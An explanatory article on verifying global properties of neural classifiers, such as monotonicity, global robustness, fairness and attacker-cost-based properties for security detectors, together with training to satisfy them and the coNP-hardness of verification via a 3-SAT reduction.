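# Verifying global properties of neural classifiers, and training classifiers to satisfy them

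## What is being asked when a classifier is verified for all inputs?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, for example web pages into harmless and malicious ones. Developers usually train a classifier instead of writing its sorting rule by hand. A training procedure adjusts the program's numerical parameters until its outputs agree with a set of labelled examples, and the developers then measure its accuracy on further labelled examples, the test set. Researchers in neural network verification also want a mathematical proof that a trained network's outputs meet a stated requirement.

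Most work on verifying neural classifiers concerns the immediate surroundings of known inputs, such as a test photograph with slightly altered pixels. A global property is a requirement on the classifier's behavior for every input in a stated input space. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a detector for cryptojacking, the practice of mining cryptocurrency on the computers of a page's visitors. Mining pages tend to run many background threads ("web workers"), so the detector should never rate a page as less suspicious because it runs more of them, whatever its other features are. The two problems are to find out whether a trained classifier meets such requirements and to train an accurate classifier that does.

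### Classifiers as functions

A classifier is a function F with adjustable parameters θ, its weights. It takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, xₙ), the features of the input. With two classes, it returns a single number, the score. Chen and colleagues set the decision threshold at zero, so the classifier predicts "positive" (malicious, in their applications) when F(x) ≥ 0 and "negative" otherwise. A function g, such as the sigmoid, can turn the score into a probability between 0 and 1. With more than two classes, the classifier returns one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the distance between the score and the threshold or, with more than two classes, between the highest and second-highest scores.

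A neural network computes its scores in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024, *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*). In the networks that researchers verify, this function is most often the ReLU, defined by ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no ReLU switches between these two modes, the whole network is a linear function of its input.

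Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, two ReLU neurons and one output:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

A threshold of 1 turns it into a classifier, with the class "positive" when f(x) ≥ 1. At the input (0.5, 0.5), the two neurons output 1 and 0, so the score is 1 and the class is positive with no margin. At (0.2, 0.6), the first neuron outputs 0.8, and the second receives −0.4 and outputs 0, so the score is 0.8 and the class is negative. At (0.6, 0.1), the neurons output 0.7 and 0.5, so the score is 1.2 and the class is positive.

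The formula simplifies. On the square [0,1]² the sum x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the first ReLU has no effect. The second neuron is unstable, meaning that its input can have either sign: where x₁ is below x₂ it contributes nothing and the score is x₁ + x₂, and elsewhere the two terms add up to 2x₁. Hence

f(x) = max(x₁ + x₂, 2x₁),

and the positive class consists of all points with x₁ ≥ 0.5 or x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1. Nobody can do this by hand for a network with thousands of neurons, which is why verification needs algorithms.

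### Test accuracy, local robustness and global properties

Test accuracy is a count over a finite list of inputs. Local robustness already covers infinitely many. Given one input x₀ and a distance ε, it requires that

for every x within distance ε of x₀, class(x) = class(x₀).

Distance here usually means the largest change in any single feature, so the inputs within distance ε of x₀ form a square around it, or a cube in higher dimensions. For x₀ = (0.2, 0.6) in the small network, the highest score in the square is 0.8 + 2ε, at the corner (0.2 + ε, 0.6 + ε), as long as ε is at most 0.4. The classifier is therefore locally robust at x₀ for every ε below 0.1. At ε = 0.1, the score at the corner (0.3, 0.7) reaches exactly 1 and the class changes.

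Developers commonly repeat this check for each test input and report the share that passes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give such figures for several image classifiers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on a yearly comparison of verification tools. One classifier, for the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10, had a test accuracy of 83.54%. Its certified accuracy for pixel changes of up to 2/255 was 66.04%, which is the share of test images that it classified correctly and for which a verifier also proved local robustness.

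Such a percentage is informative about future inputs if they come from the same distribution as the test set. Chen and colleagues argue that in security applications they often don't. Malware changes from year to year, and an adversary can choose inputs unlike anything in the test set, at points where robustness fails. The small network shows how misleading the percentages can then be. Suppose every harmless input in a test set has x₁ ≤ 0.1 and x₂ ≤ 0.5, and every malicious one has x₁ ≥ 0.8. Test accuracy is 100%, and 100% of the test inputs are locally robust at ε = 0.1. Yet a malicious input at (0.5, 0.2), which scores exactly 1, escapes detection if its author lowers x₁ by 0.01.

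Checking more neighbourhoods does not solve the problem. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that a finite set of neighbourhoods cannot practically cover a high-dimensional input space, that robustness in the checked neighbourhoods implies nothing about the rest, and that each check takes time. Covering the unit square with squares of side 0.1 takes 100 squares. The Twitter spam-account detector of Chen and colleagues uses 15 features. If each feature ranged from 0 to 1, covering the input space with cubes of side 0.1 would take 10¹⁵ cubes, while the data set has about 40,000 accounts. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), most local verifiers also check neighbourhoods one at a time, even when the inputs at their centres are similar.

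A global property avoids the sampling question because it has no reference to a data set. For the small network, one such property is

for every x in [0,1]², f(x) ≤ 2,

which holds, since neither x₁ + x₂ nor 2x₁ can exceed 2. The price is that "every input" includes inputs nobody will ever submit. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen concede this for images, where most points of the input space are meaningless noise and a formal description of the meaningful ones generally does not exist. The objection has less force for a detector with a handful of interpretable features. A page with an unusual number of web workers is still a page that somebody could build.

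### Properties of one input and of two

The bound f(x) ≤ 2 concerns one input at a time. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) write properties of this type as "for every x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", where P is a condition on the input and Q a condition on the output. Their example is from ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft and have long served as a test case for verifiers. If an intruding aircraft is dangerously near, the network must not output "clear of conflict", but it may output any of the four turn advisories. Flinkow and colleagues call such a property global because it does not depend on particular data points. In the VNN-COMP report, the proposers of another benchmark class ACAS Xu among the tasks that cover only part of the state space. Both descriptions are accurate, because the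 property constrains the network on every input that satisfies P and on no others.

The web-worker requirement has a different form, because it compares two inputs. It is a case of monotonicity in a feature j:

for every x and x′ that agree in all other features, if xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ then F(x) ≤ F(x′).

This is called a hyperproperty or, more narrowly, a 2-safety property. A plainer name is "two-input property". Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, explain why one input is no longer enough. In a local check, the class of the fixed input x₀ is known, so a single run of the network on a nearby x shows whether x violates the requirement. Without a fixed reference point, an output can be judged only by comparing it with a second one. Suppose the requirement is that changing x₂ alone must never change the small network's class. The inputs (0.2,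 0.6) and (0.2, 0.9) violate it together because their scores, 0.8 and 1.1, put them in different classes, but neither input violates it alone. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, note that local robustness has one unknown input and global robustness has two. For a network with n features, the global search therefore runs over 2n numbers.

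The small network is monotone in x₂ over its input space, which excludes negative values. Although x₂ enters the second neuron with weight −1, raising x₂ by t raises the first neuron's output by t and lowers the second's by at most t, so the score never falls. If negative inputs were allowed, the property would fail, because raising x₂ from −1 to 0 at x₁ = 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0. A claim that a classifier is monotone therefore needs to specify the set of inputs.

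Tools have been slow to support two-input questions. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the first version of the standard language for verification queries assumed a single network with a single input. Users who needed two runs had to merge two copies of the network into one file, which kept verifiers from sharing information between the copies. The new version allows several applications of the same network in one query. In the 2026 competition, 50 of the 3,618 verification tasks came from a monotonicity benchmark on ACAS Xu that existed only in the new format.

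### What a verifier returns

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a network with fixed weights has a given property. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes the result as 1 if the verifier proves that the property holds, −1 if it finds a counterexample (an input, or a pair of inputs, on which the property fails), and 0 if the analysis is inconclusive. Running out of time amounts to an inconclusive result.

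Outsiders can check a counterexample much more easily than a claim that none exists, because they only have to run the network on it. The rules that Ladner and colleagues describe reflect this by requiring a tool that reports a violation to produce a valid counterexample when two tools give conflicting results. Correctly reporting a violation or its absence earns 10 points, an inconclusive result earns none, and a wrong one loses 150.

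A verifier is sound if it is always right when it returns "holds", and complete if, given enough time, it always settles the question. (Boetius and Leue define the terms slightly differently. Their soundness also rules out rejecting a property that holds, and their completeness means that the verifier terminates.) Neither quality implies the other. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but not complete. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, can wrongly return "holds". It estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and optimisation, and returns "holds" if the estimated range contains no violation. Because the search may miss part of the true range, its developers call these results high-confidence but unsound.

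Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete because they calculate with a relaxation, a simpler set that contains every value the network can produce. In the crudest relaxation of the small network, the first neuron outputs at most 2 and the second at most 1, so the score is at most 3. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that f(x) ≤ 2.5 everywhere, which is true. The apparent violation combines the first neuron's output of 2, which occurs only at (1, 1), with the second's output of 1, which occurs only at (1, 0). A violation like this, which the approximation allows but the real network never produces, is called a spurious counterexample. For the two-input case, Fukuda and colleagues describe running the network on the reported pair to check whether the outputs break the requirement. If they don't, an incomplete verifier may have to return "unknown". A complete verifier continues,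 for instance by treating x₁ < x₂ and x₁ ≥ x₂ as separate cases, and finds that the true maximum is 2.

The time a verifier needs is a serious limitation in practice. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with the certified accuracy of 66.04%, the verifier failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on 6.58% of the test images. A wider network had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, but 14.33% of its checks timed out. The true share of images on which the classifier is both correct and robust may therefore be as high as 72.6% for the first network and 74.6% for the second, so which network is more robust cannot be determined from the published figures.

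Rounding adds a smaller uncertainty. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while computers run networks with limited precision. In the small network, (0.5, 0.5) lies exactly on the threshold, but in a network with less tidy numbers, rounding may put such a point on either side. The competition now accepts, without penalty, counterexamples that miss the output condition by up to 10⁻⁴, but does not let them overturn another tool's "holds".

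### The model synthesis problem

Everything so far takes the weights as given. Chen and colleagues start one step earlier, with a set Φ of global properties and a training set D of inputs x with labels y. Their model synthesis problem is to find weights θ that

minimise Σ L(y, g(F_θ(x))), summed over the examples in D,

subject to: F_θ satisfies φ, for every property φ in Φ.

The loss L grows as the predicted probability moves away from the correct label. The second line adds a constraint to ordinary training by excluding any weights that violate a property for even one input, or one pair of inputs, however low their loss.

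For any fixed θ, the constraint is exactly the question that a verifier tries to answer. A version of the small network with one adjustable weight w makes the connection visible:

f_w(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − w·x₂)

Let the required property be monotonicity in x₂ on the unit square. The original network has w = 1 and satisfies the property. With w = 2 the property fails, because raising x₂ from 0 to 0.3 at x₁ = 0.6 lowers the score from 1.2 to 0.9 and changes the classification from positive to negative. Where the second neuron is active, raising x₂ by a small amount t changes the score by (1 − w)·t, so the property holds exactly when w ≤ 1. A verifier checks whether a given value of w is admissible. Synthesis has to find the admissible value with the lowest loss, which may reduce accuracy on the training data if they favour w = 2. Training for a property therefore takes more than a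 good verifier, because the admissible set is a simple inequality for this single weight but cannot be written down in advance for a realistic network.

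## Which global properties can a useful classifier satisfy?

Local robustness requires every input near a fixed x₀ to have the same class as x₀. If the same must be true around every input at once, the requirement becomes

for every x and x′ within distance ε of each other, class(x) = class(x′).

Boetius and Leue note that this forces a network to give the same output for all inputs. Suppose the input space is connected, meaning that a continuous path within it joins any two inputs a and b. We can choose points along the path from a to b so that each lies within ε of the previous one, and a smaller ε only requires more points. Neighbouring points must have the same class, so a and b must as well, and the classifier is constant. In the small network with ε = 0.1, the points (0, 0), (0.1, 0), …, (1, 0) form such a chain. The score rises from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2, and the class changes between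 (0.4, 0), which scores 0.8, and (0.5, 0), which scores 1.

Better training cannot help, because every non-constant classifier on a connected space has a decision boundary, where inputs of different classes lie arbitrarily close together. The argument can fail if the space has gaps. For example, if a detector's only input is whether a page uses WebAssembly, a format for fast code in browsers, and this feature is either 0 or 1, then no two inputs within 0.1 of each other get different classes. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier fairness verifiers that relied on such gaps. Both divided the input space by its categorical features and compared only inputs within the same part. Athavale and colleagues object that this doesn't allow the class to change when only a continuous feature changes.

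### Making room for the decision boundary

One repair lets the classifier decline to answer. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, add an extra class ⊥, which means "no answer", and require that

for every x and x′ within distance ε, class(x) = class(x′) or class(x) = ⊥ or class(x′) = ⊥.

The classifier can still assign different classes, but a strip of abstentions at least ε wide has to separate them. In the small network, the score is the larger of x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁. Moving each feature by at most 0.1 changes both by at most 0.2, so the score also changes by at most 0.2. If the classifier abstains whenever the score is between 0.9 and 1.1 inclusive, a positive answer requires a score above 1.1 and a negative answer requires one below 0.9. These scores are more than 0.2 apart, so the property holds for ε = 0.1, but the classifier gives no answer on 14.5%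 of the unit square. Leino and colleagues build the abstention into the network itself and hope that training will move the strip to where no realistic inputs lie.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen let the classifier answer everywhere but exempt inputs with a small margin from the guarantee. For a chosen class k and a margin δ > 0, they require that

for every x of class k and every x′ within distance ε, if margin(x) ≥ δ then class(x′) = class(x).

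If this holds for some δ, it also holds for every larger one, because fewer inputs meet the condition, so the smallest δ that works is the most informative. For the positive class of the small network and ε = 0.1, it is 0.2, because an input that scores at least 1.2 cannot fall below 1. At any smaller margin, some inputs can flip. For example, (0.4, 0.79) scores 1.19, a margin of 0.19, and lowering both features by 0.1 gives (0.3, 0.69), which scores 0.99 and is negative. For the negative class, any margin above 0.2 suffices, but exactly 0.2 does not, as the earlier move from (0.2, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.7) showed. Inputs with a margin below 0.2, which are exempt, make up 28% of the unit square.

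The definition also works for perturbations other than small changes to each feature, such as brightening an image, shifting it or blackening a patch. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen define a targeted version, which forbids the classification from changing to one particular class. It suits developers who could accept a perturbed image of a dog being classified as a cat, but not as a truck.

Many classifiers report a probability for each class, and a threshold on that probability can replace the margin. The usual conversion is the softmax function. If a network outputs the scores z₁, …, z_m and z_k is the highest, its confidence is

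conf(x) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_m)).

In their 2024 paper, Athavale and colleagues require that

for every x and x′ within distance ε, if conf(x) > τ then class(x) = class(x′).

With two classes, the confidence depends only on the margin, and a confidence threshold of τ corresponds to a margin of ln(τ/(1 − τ)). The small network's margin of 0.2 gives a confidence of 55%. With more classes, the confidence also depends on the other scores. For example, the scores (ln 3, 0) give a confidence of 75% and the scores (ln 3, 0, 0) give 60%, although the margin is the same.

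In 2026, Athavale and colleagues proposed a weaker property, which applies the threshold to both inputs:

for every x and x′ within distance ε, if conf(x) > τ and conf(x′) > τ then class(x) = class(x′).

They call this version symmetric and the earlier one asymmetric. In their example, a network classifies a picture as a dog with 95% confidence and, after a few pixels are changed, as a cat with 60%. The asymmetric property with τ = 80% forbids this, while the symmetric one allows it, on the grounds that a careful user would reject any answer below 80% anyway. In the small network, the symmetric property needs a margin of only 0.1, or a confidence of 52.5%, because two confident answers of different classes must differ by more than twice the margin. This is the abstention strip described earlier. If every answer with a confidence of at most τ counts as ⊥, the symmetric property is the same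 as Leino and colleagues' definition.

The appropriate version depends on what happens to uncertain answers. If an analyst reviews them, the symmetric property is enough. But if a browser lets through every page that the detector rates as harmless, an attacker can succeed by changing a high-confidence "malicious" rating to a low-confidence "harmless" one. Only the asymmetric property rules this out.

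A further option is to drop classes from the property and limit the scores directly. In one of the versions that Boetius and Leue formalise,

for every x and x′ within distance ε, |F_k(x) − F_k(x′)| ≤ c for every class k,

where F_k is the score of class k. The decision boundary causes no difficulty here because a score may cross the threshold gradually. For the small network and ε = 0.1, the smallest possible c is 0.2. If the permitted change grows in proportion to the distance, the property is Lipschitz continuity, |F_k(x) − F_k(x′)| ≤ K · distance(x, x′), and the small network satisfies it with K = 2.

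Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that such a bound does not capture whether the class changes, which is what matters for a classifier. With two classes, a bound of c does guarantee the class of every input with a margin above c. With more classes, the guarantee requires a margin above 2c, since one score can fall while another rises. But the guarantee may be far too cautious. For example, replacing the small network's score f by f + 10·ReLU(f − 1.5) makes it much steeper at high scores. All classes stay the same, and a margin of 0.2 is still sufficient for the positive class. But the largest possible change in the score rises from 0.2 to 2.2, because of inputs that are nowhere near the boundary.

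### Properties that reflect an attacker's costs

All of these definitions treat features alike, which suits pixels. For security classifiers, Chen and colleagues argue that some features are harder for an attacker to change than others. They call a feature low-cost if changing it to an arbitrary value takes no significant time, effort or money. Only one of the seven features in their cryptojacking detector, the use of known hash functions, is low-cost, because an attacker can evade it by renaming the function. They define five properties, each for a different kind of evasion.

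Monotonicity requires that a higher value of feature j never lowers the score. It is meant to counter attacks that add harmless content. Attackers have padded malicious PDF files with innocuous material and transplanted parts of legitimate Android apps into malicious ones. If the suspicion score is monotone in the features that measure content, such additions cannot lower it. The attacker has to remove something instead, which may disable the malicious function. The requirement can also be reversed, so that a higher value never raises the score. Chen and colleagues apply this to the number of followers in a Twitter spam detector, because fake accounts with many followers are expensive. An attacker who wants to lower the score through this feature then has to pay for followers.

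Monotonicity does not help when an attacker can move a feature freely in both directions. Stability limits what such a change can achieve:

for every x and x′ that agree in all features except j, |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c.

There is no ε, since the attacker may change feature j to any value. If several features are low-cost, the bound is c times the number of features changed. In the small network, the smallest c for x₂ is 1, because at x₁ = 0 the score equals x₂, which ranges from 0 to 1.

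Stability reduces the influence of a feature everywhere, even where it would help to decide a doubtful case. The high-confidence property restricts it only for clear cases. For a set J of low-cost features and a probability τ, such as 0.98,

for every x and x′ that agree in all features outside J, if g(F(x)) ≥ τ then F(x′) ≥ 0.

A page that the detector confidently rates as malicious must therefore still be classified as malicious whatever the attacker does to the features in J. Unlike the robustness definitions, the property is one-sided, because there is no need to protect against an attacker who makes a harmless page look malicious. Suppose x₂ is the low-cost feature of the small network, and let F(x) = f(x) − 1 so that the threshold is zero. An input with f(x) ≥ 1.5 must have x₁ ≥ 0.5, so it stays positive for every x₂. The input (0.49, 1) scores slightly less, 1.49, and changing x₂ to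 0 lowers its score to 0.98, which makes it negative. The smallest sufficient margin is 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 62%.

Chen and colleagues also give a stronger condition that implies the high-confidence property. It requires that changing the features in J never lower the score by more than g⁻¹(τ), the score at which the probability reaches τ. For the small network, this bound must be 1 instead of 0.5, because lowering x₂ from 1 to 0 at x₁ = 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0. The high-confidence property does not cover that input, because it has no margin to begin with.

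If there are several groups of low-cost features, protecting confident predictions against changes to all of them at once may be too much to ask. Redundancy, the fourth property, divides the low-cost features into groups J₁, …, J_M and requires that

for every x and x′ that agree in all high-cost features and in all features of at least one group, if g(F(x)) ≥ τ then F(x′) ≥ 0.

An attacker must then change at least one feature in every group to overturn a confident detection.

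The small-neighbourhood property concerns slight changes to many features at once:

for every x and x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, |F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ c·ε, where d(x, x′) = maxᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / σᵢ.

This property bounds the change in output and measures each feature in units of its standard deviation σᵢ, because a change of 10 may be negligible for a follower count but enormous for a ratio. The cryptojacking detector uses ε = 0.2 and c = 0.5. With these values, the formula allows the score to change by at most 0.1 when every feature shifts by a fifth of its standard deviation, although the paper's text gives 0.01.

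Fairness requirements have a similar form, with a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity in the place of the low-cost feature. In the version that Athavale and colleagues verified in 2024,

for every x and x′ that differ in the sensitive attribute and by at most ε in every other feature, if conf(x) > τ then class(x) = class(x′).

With ε = 0, any classifier that ignores the sensitive attribute satisfies this property even without the confidence condition, so a non-constant classifier can satisfy it. If ε is positive for continuous features, the chain argument applies again, with the sensitive attribute switching back and forth at each step, and a non-constant classifier can satisfy the property only with the confidence condition. One of their test networks was trained on data from COMPAS, a commercial program that judges and parole officers use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.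 With ethnicity as the sensitive attribute, their verifier found a counterexample at a confidence threshold of 99% and proved the property at 99.9%.

### Guarantees without content

The COMPAS proof is of little use if hardly anyone receives a prediction with more than 99.9% confidence. A statement of the form "if conf(x) > τ, then …" is vacuously true when no input's confidence exceeds τ. For example, the small network's scores lie between 0 and 2, so its margin never exceeds 1 and its confidence never exceeds 73.1%. With τ = 75%, it therefore satisfies both confidence-based robustness properties for every ε, even one large enough to span the whole unit square.

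Athavale and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their 2026 paper. As a quick check, they ran their networks on the midpoints of the regions their verifier had analysed, and found an input above the confidence threshold for every benchmark except ACAS Xu, the aircraft advisory networks. The ACAS Xu guarantees therefore may not apply to any input. A single input above the threshold shows that a guarantee is not empty, but a developer would also want to know what share of ordinary inputs it covers.

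Whether a classifier satisfies a confidence-based property also depends on the scale of its scores, so two classifiers can agree on every input even though only one satisfies the property. Multiplying the small network's F(x) = f(x) − 1 by 10 keeps every input's class but raises the highest confidence above 99.9%. The asymmetric property with τ = 75% and ε = 0.1 is then false, because the input (0.5, 0.65) is now positive with 82% confidence, while (0.4, 0.55) is negative. Dividing bounded scores by a large enough number makes a classifier satisfy stability, the high-confidence property and the small-neighbourhood property without changing any classification. The training loss discourages such scaling because it penalises low-confidence predictions even when they are correct, but the scaling cannot be detected from test accuracy. Monotonicity does not depend on the scale.

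One property can also make another redundant. For the cryptojacking detector, Chen and colleagues specify stability for all seven features with c = 0.1. An attacker who changes the features one at a time can then move the score by at most 0.7 in total. If the classifier uses both classes, some input has a negative score, so no score can reach 0.7 and, with a sigmoid as g, no probability can reach 67%. Such a classifier automatically satisfies the high-confidence property at 0.98.

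A constant classifier trivially satisfies all the properties above, because it never lowers a score, never changes a class and treats all groups alike. Leino and colleagues note that a network that always answers ⊥ likewise satisfies their definition. They therefore judge a network by the share of test inputs that it classifies both correctly and robustly, so abstentions count against it. The loss in the model synthesis problem also penalizes such trivial solutions. A proof that a classifier has a global property should be reported with the classifier's accuracy and, for confidence-based properties, the share of inputs that exceed the threshold.

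### Every input, or every realistic input

The phrase "for every x" does not specify which inputs x includes. Boetius and Leue use a bounded box determined by the application, such as all possible pixel values. Athavale and colleagues use "global" for boxes of very different sizes. For a network that recognises human activities from 561 sensor features, they analysed the full normalised range of each feature. For ACAS Xu, they confined three of the five inputs to intervals between 0.05 and 0.08 wide, on a scale from −1 to 1.

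Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen observe that a guarantee for all inputs, even meaningless noise, also covers the meaningful ones, so nobody has to define which those are. In security, another reason to include all inputs is that an adversary can choose any of them. However, a pair of noise images may determine the smallest sufficient margin, which can then be much larger than any realistic image requires. Training for the property may also reduce accuracy for the sake of inputs that never occur. Abstention lessens this conflict, because a classifier can answer ⊥ on noise and keep its confident answers for real data.

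Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, propose to describe the realistic inputs with a generative model, a network G_k that turns a list of random numbers z into an image of class k. They require for every class k that, with probability at least 1 − η over the random choice of z,

for every z′ within distance ε of z, class(G_k(z′)) = k.

The definition allows a small probability η of failure, so it can tolerate a few failures at the decision boundary. It also requires the classifier to predict the correct class, while the other definitions require only a consistent one. It perturbs the random numbers rather than the pixels, so the two images may look more different than in an ordinary robustness test.

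How useful this is depends on the generator. Fijalkow and Gupta asked five people to judge 100 generated images of handwritten digits. The judges identified 96 correctly, and the other four were rubbish or misidentified, so even a perfect classifier could not be expected to score much above 96%. Two generators trained in the same way on separate sets of about 17,000 images per digit led to nearly the same results, but using a different kind of training data made a large difference. One classifier with a test accuracy of 99.79% was right on 98.89% of the images from a standard generator, but on only 92.82% of those from a generator whose training images included rotated, sheared and shifted digits. The choice of the generator's training data therefore determines which images count as realistic. These figures are for unperturbed images. Checking the full robustness definition would have required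 tens of thousands of local checks, each lasting up to a few minutes, so Fijalkow and Gupta searched for counterexamples instead.

A classifier can satisfy even the definition that failed at the outset if its inputs are restricted. Suppose that every realistic input of the small network falls within the ranges of the earlier test set (x₁ ≤ 0.1 and x₂ ≤ 0.5 if harmless, x₁ ≥ 0.8 if malicious). Any two inputs in these regions that are within 0.1 of each other then have the same class, because the regions are 0.7 apart and the decision boundary runs through the gap between them. This guarantee may be enough for a developer whose classifier handles images that arise without an adversary. But it does not cover the evasive input at (0.5, 0.2), which lies in the gap, so the whole box is the safer choice for a malware detector.

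## How hard is it to decide whether a network has a global property?

A few lines of algebra settled each property of the small network. Larger ReLU networks can also always be checked by going through every combination of neurons being on (passing their input through) or off (returning zero), but a network with m ReLUs has 2ᵐ combinations. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Complexity theory studies whether any method can avoid this kind of growth.

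### Certificates for violations

Complexity theorists classify yes-or-no problems by how the solution time grows with the length of the input. A problem is in the class P if some algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of that length. It is in NP if every instance with the answer "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Finding a certificate may take far longer than checking it, just as solving a sudoku takes longer than checking a completed grid. A problem is in coNP if every instance with the answer "no" has such a certificate.

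A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and coNP-completeness is defined the same way for coNP. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give one for all of them. Nobody has found such an algorithm in more than fifty years. Most researchers believe none exists (P ≠ NP), but this is unproven.

The question "does the network have the property?" fits coNP, because a violation proves that the answer is "no". Much of the literature is about the reverse question, called reachability, which is whether some input in a given set has an output in another given set. If the second set consists of the forbidden outputs, "yes" means that the property fails, so a proof that reachability is NP-complete also proves that verification is coNP-complete.

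The obvious certificate for a violation is a counterexample. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used this idea in *Reluplex*, which introduced an exact verifier of that name, to argue that reachability is in NP. Their procedure guesses an input, runs the network on it and checks the output. Sälzer and Lange (2021) found a gap in this argument in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. A certificate has to be short, and the argument doesn't rule out the possibility that every counterexample has an enormous number of digits.

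Their own certificate is the on/off pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU. Suppose somebody claims that the small network violates the property f(x) ≤ 1.9 on the unit square, and offers the pattern "both neurons on" as evidence. With this pattern, every condition is a linear inequality:

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) > 1.9.

A system like this is a linear program, and polynomial-time algorithms can determine whether it has a solution. Here (1, 0) is a solution, so the claim is correct. A solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution with a moderate number of digits, so whenever a counterexample exists, a short one does too. The repair therefore also makes the original argument valid.

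A single pattern can refute a property, but proving one from patterns alone requires ruling out every pattern. To prove that f(x) ≤ 2, for example, a checker has to find that none of the four patterns has a solution. Other proofs may be shorter, but if every property that holds had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers also doubt.

### A logical formula written as a network

Translating one NP-complete problem into reachability is enough to show that reachability is as hard as anything in NP. The usual choice is 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a logical formula made of clauses, each of which joins up to three literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation, and the literals in a clause use different variables. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables makes all clauses true.

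For a formula with n variables and k clauses, the network gets one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 per variable, where 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false". A literal has the value xᵢ, or 1 − xᵢ if it is negated. The network computes

G(x) = Σ ReLU(1 − sum of the clause's literals) + Σ (1/2 − |xᵢ − 1/2|),

with the first sum over the clauses and the second over the variables. Since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), this takes k + 2n ReLUs in a single hidden layer. No term is ever negative on [0,1]ⁿ. The variable terms all vanish only if every xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1, and at such a point a clause contributes 0 if it is true and 1 if it is false. So G(x) = 0 exactly when x is a satisfying assignment.

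Take the formula

(x₁ or x₂) and (x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂),

which is true only if both variables are. Its clause terms are ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Adding the clause (not x₁ or not x₂) contributes the term ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and makes the formula unsatisfiable.

| Input | Variable terms | G with three clauses | G with four clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
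| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.75, 0.5) | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |

At (0.5, 0.5), the two literals of every clause add up to 1, so every clause term is zero, even though no assignment satisfies all four clauses. G is positive there only because of the variable terms.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, G is at least 1 everywhere. Rounding each coordinate of x to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives a point where some clause is false, so all of that clause's literals are 0 there. At x, those literals sum to at most the total distance by which rounding moved the clause's variables. The clause's term in G is therefore at least 1 minus that distance, and the variable terms add the distance back, so together these terms are at least 1.

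Subtracting 1/2 from G gives a classifier that classifies every input as positive exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A verifier that could quickly check this property for every network could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT. Allowing some error in the score would not help, because the lowest value of G is either 0 or at least 1, so an estimate of it that is off by 0.4 still distinguishes the two cases.

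The same construction works for monotonicity if we add an input y between 0 and 1 and let the score be −ReLU(y − G(x)). If the formula is unsatisfiable, G(x) is never below y, so the score is always 0, which is monotone in y. If x is a satisfying assignment, the score is −y, which falls as y rises. Deciding whether a network with two hidden layers is monotone in a single feature is therefore coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in coNP. The stability property of Chen and colleagues is also coNP-hard to decide, because changing y changes the score by up to 1 if the formula is satisfiable and not at all otherwise.

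### From the first proof to a single hidden layer

Katz and colleagues also translated 3-SAT, but used a different device to force inputs towards 0 or 1. For a small ε, they computed ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They intended this condition to hold only if x is within ε of 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange showed that it holds for every x between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, for instance, both terms are 0. The translation of the four-clause formula above would therefore accept (0.5, 0.5), and the formula would wrongly count as satisfiable. Katz and colleagues corrected the device in a later, extended version of their paper, but left the gap about the length of certificates. Their claim of NP-completeness is correct, although their first proof established neither NP-hardness nor membership in NP.

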